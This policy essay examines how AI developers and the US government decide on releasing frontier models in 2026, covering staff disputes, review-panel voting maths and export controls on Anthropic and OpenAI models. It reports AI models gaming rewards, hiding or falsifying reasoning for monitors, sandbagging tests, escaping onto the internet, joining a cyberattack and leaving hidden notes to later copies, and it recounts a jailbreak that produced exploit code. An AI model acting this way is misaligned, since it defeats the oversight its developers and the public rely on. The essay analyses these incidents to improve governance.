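A week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported a much wider disagreement. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. The sources said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

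They gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and gets rewards for results that score well. A more capable model finds more ways to get the reward without doing what the developer wanted, including ways around safety rules. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors.

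People at the companies and in the wider research community were debating several responses:

- Developers could stop releasing their most advanced models to the public and use them only internally.
- They could keep the models inside but sell narrower products built on them, for example for science, mathematics or business.
- They could stop training more capable models.

None of these was a decision. Exame (2026) reports that neither company had announced a general halt to releases, and that OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, in ChatGPT the day before Mills's report. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them, but his proposal didn't commit OpenAI to stopping.

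The report doesn't name any of the employees or identify the models whose release they oppose. It gives no test results and doesn't say how many people at each company hold each view. Some sources worked outside both companies. Employees said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report includes no response from executives to that charge. A reporter looking into a safety dispute is more likely to hear from worried employees than satisfied ones, so two dozen sources can't show what most employees think.

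Public documents support part of what the sources said. OpenAI's system card reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor, so the sources' claim that stronger unreleased models also do this is believable. Their claim that nobody can control those models is harder to assess, because a model that escapes a badly built test system may still be controllable in a better one.

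Both companies replied to Mills, and neither denied that the debate existed. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility begins during training and covers its own use of its models. It said that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed an early stage of training for one recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is an objection to the first option on the list.

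### Does keeping a model internal make it safe?

Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 support Anthropic's point. In one, an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, OpenAI told an unreleased model to keep its test results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares such cases to an aeroplane crashing on bystanders during a test flight.

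The internal version of a model can also have weaker protection than the public one, because researchers often work with versions that lack the usual refusals. The model in the Hugging Face attack was being used inside OpenAI without the safeguards that the company's public products had at the time. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would probably have prevented the attack.

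Internal use reduces the number of tasks and users, and keeps the model away from most criminals. As an invented example, suppose a model with public safeguards does something seriously unauthorised in 1 in a million tasks, and customers give it 10 million tasks a day. That makes 10 incidents a day. With weaker internal safeguards the rate might be 20 in a million, but if staff give it only 200,000 tasks a day, there will be 4 incidents a day. Internal use can therefore produce fewer incidents even when each task is much riskier.

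But the internal incidents may be worse, because the model works close to the company's code and weights. Staff are also a risk, and Transformer describes how a malicious employee could get a model without safeguards to attack other companies or hand its own weights to a foreign government.

Models also help build the next models. The GPT-6.2 system card describes how a model could alter the results of experiments, produce bad training data or put flaws into research software. Such work might look ordinary and do no harm until a later model depends on it. A company that keeps its best model for AI research gives it more opportunities to do this and leaves fewer outsiders able to notice.

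Monitoring limits some of this harm. In August OpenAI said its monitoring would raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By late September, Asianet Newsable reported that the time was 15 minutes. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for days, as the one on Hugging Face did, but too slow to stop a model from sending out a password.

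Anthropic's point is therefore right about a model that acts against instructions and only partly right about misuse. Keeping a model internal prevents most misuse by outsiders, but the developer still has to show that the model is safe enough for its own staff to use. If the developer can't show this, it should restrict internal use too.

Narrower products, such as a service that returns checked mathematical proofs, would give customers little opportunity to misuse the model. But the company still has to run the model to produce the proofs, and researchers quoted in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* warned that even internal testing carries risks. Ending training is the only one of the three options that prevents new risks from more capable models, but it doesn't reduce the risks from models the company already has, and competitors could continue training.

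### A procedure for disagreements

People who disagree about a release often mean different things by "safe". One employee may worry about criminals, another about the model's honesty, and a third may think training such models should stop altogether. A company can make progress by turning the disagreement into a question, then choosing a test to answer it, a person responsible for the answer and a deadline. The table applies this to an invented dispute about a model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

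| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Name who decides | A panel of five, of whom four must approve release |
| Write down the disputed claim | The model uses tools or accounts without permission in at least 1 in 1,000 long tasks |
| Choose what happens meanwhile | Customers keep the older model, and staff use the new one only without internet access |
| Agree what would settle it | 3,000 new tasks, written by people who didn't train the model |
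| Set a review date | Four weeks later |
| Record dissent | Each panel member writes down a verdict and reasons before the discussion |
| Protect people who object | Anyone can take an objection directly to a committee of the board |

The disputed claim has to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. For example, if the model broke the rules in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, it would complete 3,000 tasks without a violation only about 5% of the time. Finding no violations in 3,000 tasks would therefore be strong evidence that the rate is lower, provided that the tasks resemble real use and the model doesn't recognise them as a test.

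The people involved should also agree in advance on what to do if the test finds violations. A model that breaks the rules in only 1 of every 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the claimed rate, would still produce at least one violation in 3,000 tasks about a quarter of the time. The panel could require a larger test after one violation and more training after several. Larger tests are practical, as OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated versions of its own staff's programming tasks. Astra was flagged for serious misconduct about half as many times as Sol.

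Agreeing on the evidence first is most useful when test results conflict, as the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra did. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's own tests, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found mixed results. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and deliberately did worse on them. Somebody who wanted to release the model could cite OpenAI's results, and an opponent could cite Sequitur's. Agreeing beforehand which result would count, or that the highest score would count for a dangerous ability, would stop both from choosing the result that suited them.

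#### What happens while the question is open

A dispute can last for months, so what the company does by default until somebody decides can matter as much as the final decision. As with release itself, the better default depends on how easily the developer could undo the next step, such as publishing weights or giving the model access to the company's code.

The default should also cover internal use. Otherwise, a model that some staff consider uncontrollable will keep working on the company's systems while the dispute continues. OpenAI set a default of this kind in August 2026. It thought Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for hacking, so it paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls.

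The default needs a review date because whoever benefits from it has little reason to settle the dispute. The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of fixing the length of a delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A review date is compatible with her view if it requires a decision without determining the outcome. After four weeks the panel could release the model, extend the hold for a stated reason or cancel the version. It shouldn't release the model merely because the time has run out, or keep holding it because nobody put the question on an agenda.

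#### Dissent and protection

Anthropic set a useful precedent in 2025 by publishing an outside reviewer's objection to a model along with the steps it had taken since. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 after that version tried to write self-spreading malware and left hidden notes to later copies of itself. Anthropic published that advice when it released the model, according to BNN Bloomberg's *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (2025), and described the safeguards and extra monitoring in the released version.

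A company could treat staff objections the same way, at least in a record for its board that contains each objection, the reply, and what each side expected to happen. Months later, someone could check who had been right and give more weight to people whose warnings had proved accurate. The record would also preserve an objection after its author leaves. Axios lists four senior safety or ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI by August 2026. Whatever their reasons for leaving, the company lost people who knew why it had made its earlier decisions.

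Employees will object openly only if doing so won't harm their careers. They need a way to reach the board without going through a manager responsible for the launch, and a promise that objecting won't affect their pay or promotion. The same protection should cover people who think the company is withholding a model without good reason, since they may find it just as hard to speak up in a team that values caution. An anonymous survey could also show the board how common each view is, which the public could not learn from Mills's two dozen sources.

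Protection for employees who dissent does not extend to publishing a model's weights because they think the company is too cautious. Publishing makes the decision for everyone, whereas telling the board or a regulator that a model is dangerous leaves the decision to somebody else.

### Who decides at the companies

The published rules cover who decides in more detail than how to handle a disagreement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's committee provides oversight. The framework also sets a default by requiring a High-capability model to have adequate safeguards before release.

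That default would not have settled the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets firm thresholds for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It sets none for honesty or staying within authority, so OpenAI must have held the model back under some other standard. A company whose hardest disputes are about how a model behaves also needs written thresholds for behavior.

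The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A rival's release can lower the marginal risk of releasing a similar model, but this rule also gives people who favour release a new argument during a dispute. The company should make them show that the rival's model can substitute for its own on the disputed ability.

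Anthropic's process in February 2026 had more stages before the final decision. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes one team that tested for particular abilities, another that criticised the findings, and a Responsible Scaling Officer who received both teams' work. After that, thezvi writes, the chief executive "decides whatever he wants". This is a critic's summary, and Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month. The team of internal critics is still a good idea, because its members are assigned to raise objections and don't have to volunteer. Anthropic's usual tests could not rule out a higher level of ability in AI research, and thezvi was alarmed that the company had relied on a survey of employees instead. A survey can gather experience that tests miss, but employees who use the same model for similar work may all misjudge it in the same way.

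The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed general release of a model that reached one of its capability thresholds only if a corporate governance body accepted the safety case. At all three companies, then, the final decision lay with the company's own leaders, who have a stake in the outcome. That is a reason to record when they overrule their advisers, though it doesn't make their decisions wrong.

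### How many people should have to agree

Suppose five reviewers independently judge whether a model is safe to release, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If the model is harmful and a single approval is enough to release it, the company holds it back only if all five judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the company releases a harmful model 67% of the time. Requiring more approvals reduces this risk but makes the company more likely to hold back a safe model.

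| Approvals needed out of five | Harmful model released | Sound model held back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 3 (a majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.03% | 67% |

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the problem in the first row the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, the one most optimistic about it decides for everyone. The action will then happen too often, even if they all mean well and each is usually right. They suggest that people should defer to the group's judgement, for example by voting.

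The rule in the last row has the opposite problem, because it keeps two out of three sound models inside the company. Any reviewer can block a release, so the most pessimistic one decides. Giving every worried employee a veto would therefore be a mistake unless wrongly releasing a model is enormously worse than wrongly delaying one.

In the table, moving from three required approvals to four lowers the chance of releasing a harmful model by 5.12 percentage points and raises the chance of holding back a sound one by 20.48 points, four times as much. If half of the disputed models are harmful, requiring a fourth approval is worthwhile when releasing a harmful model is more than four times as bad as holding back a sound one, and requiring a fifth is worthwhile only when it is more than 64 times as bad. A majority is therefore enough for a small upgrade whose faults the developer can correct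 quickly, while unanimity makes sense for a release such as open weights for a model that could help to make biological weapons.

If an executive can overrule the reviewers, also errs 20% of the time and ignores the panel, the company releases 20% of harmful models, however good the panel's voting rule is. If release needs both a majority of the panel and the executive's approval, the company releases only about 1.2% of harmful models but holds back about 25% of sound ones. As a compromise, the executive could stop a release alone but would need the board's agreement to release a model against the panel's advice.

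#### Why five reviewers may be worth little more than one

These figures hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but they read the same test reports and work for the same company. A model that recognises the main test and behaves well during it can mislead all five reviewers at once.

Suppose the shared evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, and every reviewer is wrong in those cases. In the other 90%, each errs independently about 11% of the time, so each reviewer is still wrong in 20% of all cases. The chance that all five approve a harmful model is then about 10%, more than 300 times the figure in the table. The chance that a majority approves it is about 11%. Requiring unanimity therefore adds almost no protection beyond a majority vote, because the reviewers are most likely to all be wrong when the evidence they share is misleading.

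The company would gain more from a second source of evidence than from a sixth reviewer. It could give some reviewers the results from an outside tester that wrote its own tasks, and others the records of how the model behaved in internal use. Reviewers should write down their verdicts before talking to each other, so that the most senior person's opinion doesn't influence the rest. The company should assign at least one of them to look for reasons the main test might be wrong. Disagreement among these reviewers is useful information, so the panel should find out what caused it before counting votes.

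The curse also applies across companies. If five developers have equally capable models and each uses a majority vote with the error rate in the table, the chance that at least one of them releases a harmful model is about 26%. If each requires unanimity, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Each developer would then hold back a sound model 67% of the time, but all five would do so only about 14% of the time, so the public would usually still get one. Strict rules would therefore hurt customers less than the individual company, which loses sales whenever it holds back and a competitor doesn't. These figures also assume that errors are independent, and developers that use similar training methods and tests will probably make many of the same mistakes.

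## When a government decides who gets access

A government can have the final say over who gets a company's model, even after the company has settled its internal disputes. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners, at officials' request. By 9 July anyone could buy Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but the government had not published a rule for deciding such cases.

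### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the directive to Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary review with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

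A developer that takes part can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The public may wait longer than 30 days if the partners also get early access.

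The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system through the order, because the order does not rely on any statute that would allow one.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on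 top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can usually see roughly where a request comes from, but that doesn't establish the user's nationality, since a student in Ohio may be a Canadian and therefore a foreign national. Business accounts are harder still, because the developer knows the company but not the citizenship of each employee. With criminal penalties possible, a complete shutdown was probably the only response Anthropic could be sure was legal.

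The letter gave a legal reason for the controls but no technical one. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That evening, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received no details but understood the cause to be a jailbreak. It later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

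Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the reported bypass added almost no marginal risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test. But the result covers only what was in the report, and someone might have used the same bypass to get something worse. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official gave a different explanation, blaming the way Anthropic had responded to problems with the release, which can't be settled by testing the model.

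Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. There were more than 100 of these companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the exemption included the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic could then comply by checking a list of organisations instead of each user's nationality. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the model, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

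On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to some American organisations while it discussed other partners with the government. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it considered that bypass harmless. The classifier is less convenient for customers because it interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

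### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month before its launch. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect such tight limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

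The preview began on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. The company said it agreed because it thought a limited preview was the strongest path to a broad release.

OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after technical testing and talks with its executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). A White House official objected to reports that the administration had approved the launch. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026), adding that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

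The official's account fits the June order but is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. OpenAI also agreed to the limits two weeks after it saw Anthropic lose two products in an evening. How voluntary that agreement was depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which it didn't find out.

The 13-day preview was too short to give defenders a useful head start. At Commey's illustrative rates (2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries), a partner had about an 8% chance of deploying protection before the public release and before adversaries found a substitute. The delay was therefore worthwhile only if the testers learned something that changed the release.

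### What the reviewers examined

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the review of GPT-5.6 and tested the model directly, according to AlgeriaTech, citing The Next Web. The stated concern was cybersecurity. Public accounts of the review don't describe the tasks, the pass mark or the result, and CAISI does not appear to have published a report on the model. Officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out Trump's latest AI order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

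Outsiders know CAISI's view of Fable 5 only through Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is unclear why Fable 5 had to stay off the market until Anthropic had new ones. CAISI may have reached this view only after the suspension began, or other officials may have disagreed.

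The government can reasonably keep some test results secret, because the details could teach attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. But it could still say which abilities it tested, whether safeguards were on, and whether the developer had to change anything. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether either delay prevented any harm.

### An order and a request compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
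|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control directive, with criminal and civil penalties | Request with no legal force |
| Notice | None, and both models were already in use | Before launch, after a month of previews |
| Public criteria | None | None |
| Who went without | By order, all foreign nationals; in practice, every user | Everyone except about 20 partners |
| Length | 14 days for selected users of Mythos 5, 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |
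| Ways to challenge it | Apply for a licence or go to court | OpenAI could refuse, but customers had no decision to challenge |

The order did much more damage because Anthropic's customers lost a model they were already using. It also gave them something to challenge, and one customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Mayer Brown describes several weaknesses in the government's legal position. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although its export bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software did not count as an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which implies that it lacks that power now. And no earlier rule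 of this kind had required a licence for every foreign person regardless of country. But Mayer Brown thought the public record supported the fear of foreign military intelligence. Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, probably sooner than a court would have ruled on them.

A hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 in June but wasn't among the 20 partners had no formal order to challenge. It couldn't show that it met the criteria for access because nobody had published any, and the White House denied making a decision. An informal request is easier on the developer than a formal order, but it can leave customers with less protection.

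### The case for a government role

Governments have information that developers lack. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is trying to get a particular model, or that a flaw in the power grid will take months to repair. It can also test models on classified tasks that developers have never seen and so can't have trained the models on.

A government is also supposed to act for everyone a disaster could hurt, and voters can remove it, whereas a developer bears only a small share of the harm. A government can also impose the same limit on competing developers, so that a cautious one doesn't lose customers to the others. Anthropic objected to the June directive but accepted part of this argument, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

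These are better arguments for sharing information and setting common rules than for approving individual customers. An agency that knows something about a customer can warn the developer without reviewing all the others. The government also made little use of its advantages when it restricted Fable 5. As far as outsiders know, the evidence came from Amazon, not from an intelligence agency. Officials also left GPT-5.5 on sale, although it could find the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The restriction therefore put one company at a disadvantage instead of holding all of them to the same limit. Officials may have had secret information that explains this. If so, they could have shown it to a judge in a closed hearing.

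### The case against

The most serious objection is that selection without published criteria is arbitrary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because the controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the June order created a system of pre-approval. Their agreement suggests that the worry isn't only about who is president.

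Secret selection also makes favouritism easy. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the newest model to one party's national committee before an election, or delaying a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if one did. It also points to the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic, which had been going on since February.

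The events of June are only weak evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic. Officials restricted its main competitor in the same month, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. They may have used the harsher method on Anthropic only because Fable 5 was already on sale when they heard about the bypass. But if the government had published criteria, it could have answered the suspicion by showing that it applied them to both companies.

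The directive also treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese military agency. Losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials could reply that access is harder to police abroad and that their first duty is to Americans. Those are reasons to check foreign users more carefully, but not to exclude all of them, because American companies also run software written in Europe and Asia.

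Several critics of the June events still want the government to be able to restrict a model. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress grant a temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also favours legislation, since the next administration can easily undo executive measures. A time limit would be especially useful because it would make officials justify an extension instead of waiting for the company to negotiate. Courts can be slow, and disclosure could spread a jailbreak before the developer fixes it, but a short emergency period and closed hearings would reduce both problems.

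### How the review works in practice

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the tests already under way. On 4 August the White House went through it with selected companies but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that other companies didn't know what it contained and it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

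Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the review rules secret favours the large companies that have read them. Those companies can design their tests and paperwork to match what officials expect, while a small developer has to decide whether to join a process it hasn't seen. Classifying the test questions is sensible, because developers could otherwise train their models on them, but that doesn't justify hiding how to apply, how long a review takes or what happens after a model fails.

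OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the voluntary review before its September release. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called it a "productive process", which was warmer than his description of the limits on GPT-5.6. He had reason to be polite because OpenAI needed the officials' goodwill, but no similar public dispute over approving customers followed.

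The US government has also asked to test models before its allies do. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AISI until American testers had finished. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, though AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. It is reasonable for an American agency to want to fix American systems first. But AISI publishes many of its results, so if it gets fewer models while CAISI's reports are on hold, the public loses its best independent check on developers' claims.

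A second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers controls inside the companies. Under the accord, signed on 29 September, each company is to have technical controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December, six companies agreed with officials to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

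Neither arrangement limits what the Commerce Department can do. It withdrew the June controls without settling whether it had the power to impose them, so another developer could receive a similar letter. Officials still help choose some users, since Anthropic and the US government together review each application for Anthropic's least restricted hacking tier.

### What a developer can prepare

#### Access rules that can be narrowed

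Anthropic had to shut everyone out because it couldn't identify the people the order covered. A developer can record the country, organisation and verification status of each account, build a way to suspend each group separately, and practise using it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

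Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people would be expensive and intrusive. Passport checks make more sense for less restricted versions, whose users already go through identity checks. For the public version, the developer could prepare to block access by country and offer that to officials instead of a nationality rule. It could also ask for a list of approved organisations whose foreign staff may keep working, as in the letter of 26 June.

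Better access controls could make governments more willing to use them, because an order that inconveniences only foreigners does a politician little harm at home. That is a drawback, but a developer without such controls may have to cut off all its customers to comply with an order.

#### Evidence agreed in advance

On the evening of the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. A developer and its government could agree beforehand that officials will share any report they rely on, the developer will try to reproduce its findings within a day or two, and both will run the same tasks on the best available substitutes. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises developers to decide whether, when and on what terms to take part in the review. Those terms should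 cover who may see the model and what either side may publish.

They also need a shared measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

The Amazon report shows why it matters how the scores are combined. According to Anthropic, the technique added nothing to what other models could do, but it was easy to find and use because it consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Suppose it scores 0 out of 10 for added ability, 2 for breadth, and 9 each for ease of use and ease of discovery. The average is 5, which makes a harmless bypass look moderately serious. Multiplying the scores gives 0, which is more accurate because a bypass that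 gives attackers nothing new isn't dangerous, even if it is easy to use.

Anthropic has also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the tests. Such cooperation doesn't guarantee that a developer can release a model without restrictions. OpenAI still faced limits on GPT-5.6 after a month of previews. But officials raised their concerns before the launch, so no customer yet depended on the model.

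#### Continuity plans for customers

A business that moved its work to Fable 5 in the first three days lost access to it on a Friday evening. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a government review could now delay new abilities for companies that rely on frontier models. The June directive added the risk that these companies will lose abilities they already have.

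Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a prepared customer could have switched to Opus 4.8. A developer can name such a fallback before launch, let customers test their software on it, and switch them over automatically during a suspension. It can also state in its contracts how it will handle refunds and notify customers. Hospitals and banks that can't tolerate an interruption also need a tested model from another supplier, since a future order could cover everything one company sells.

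## Ending the restriction

A developer that restricts a model should write down at the start what would end the restriction, before anyone has test results to argue from. Suppose a developer hosts a model that can write working exploits, and it doesn't yet trust the safeguards. It admits 100 selected organisations and publishes this plan:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions for wider access | Outside testers spend 500 hours without finding a reliable way past the safeguards, and staff can review every serious misuse alert within a day |
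| Review date | After eight weeks, and every eight weeks after that |
| Reason for an earlier review | Anyone can download a model that writes exploits about as well |
| Next step | 5,000 verified users, then the public |
| Reason to withdraw access | Someone finds a reliable way past the safeguards and the developer can't block it within a day |
| Who reports | The outside testers on the safeguards and the monitoring team on misuse, both directly to a committee of the board |

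These conditions fit a worry about misuse. A worry about the model's own conduct would need different ones.

Every extra condition is likely to prolong the restriction. If a model has an 80% chance of meeting each of four independent conditions by a review, it has a 41% chance of meeting all four. If that chance is the same at every review, the model will need 2.4 reviews on average, or about 20 weeks when reviews are eight weeks apart. A developer should therefore leave out conditions that wouldn't change its decision.

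The right interval between reviews depends on what the developer wants to learn. Solaiman found no standard time frame for staged releases, but wrote that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A developer can test safeguards by attacking them for eight weeks, but would probably need longer to find out whether fraud has risen.

Each step also has to include enough users to reveal a problem. If 1 in 10,000 people would seriously misuse the model, a group of 5,000 has only a 39% chance of including even one of them. Verified users are probably more honest than average, which lowers the chance further, so finding no serious misuse among them would be weak evidence that the public wouldn't misuse the model. Early users should also be varied, which is one reason *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives for letting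 a neutral third party choose them.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only its smallest version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing.

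OpenAI wrote that it was not sure its decision to withhold the full model was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months, but set no condition for publishing the full model.

| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI reported at the time |
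|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Examples of the model's writing and a list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model about this good |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and readers found its articles almost as credible as real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model was only slightly more convincing than the August version, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

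OpenAI's early posts give the first two sizes as 117 and 345 million, but these are the same models.

In May, OpenAI listed what it had considered before the second step, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model, how much human work that took, how soon others would replicate the model, signs of real misuse, and demand for good uses. Outsiders could see which factors mattered to OpenAI but not what levels would justify the next step, so they couldn't have predicted it. OpenAI also gave the two largest versions to selected partners in AI and security, who could study the full model six months before the public got it.

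#### What the partners found

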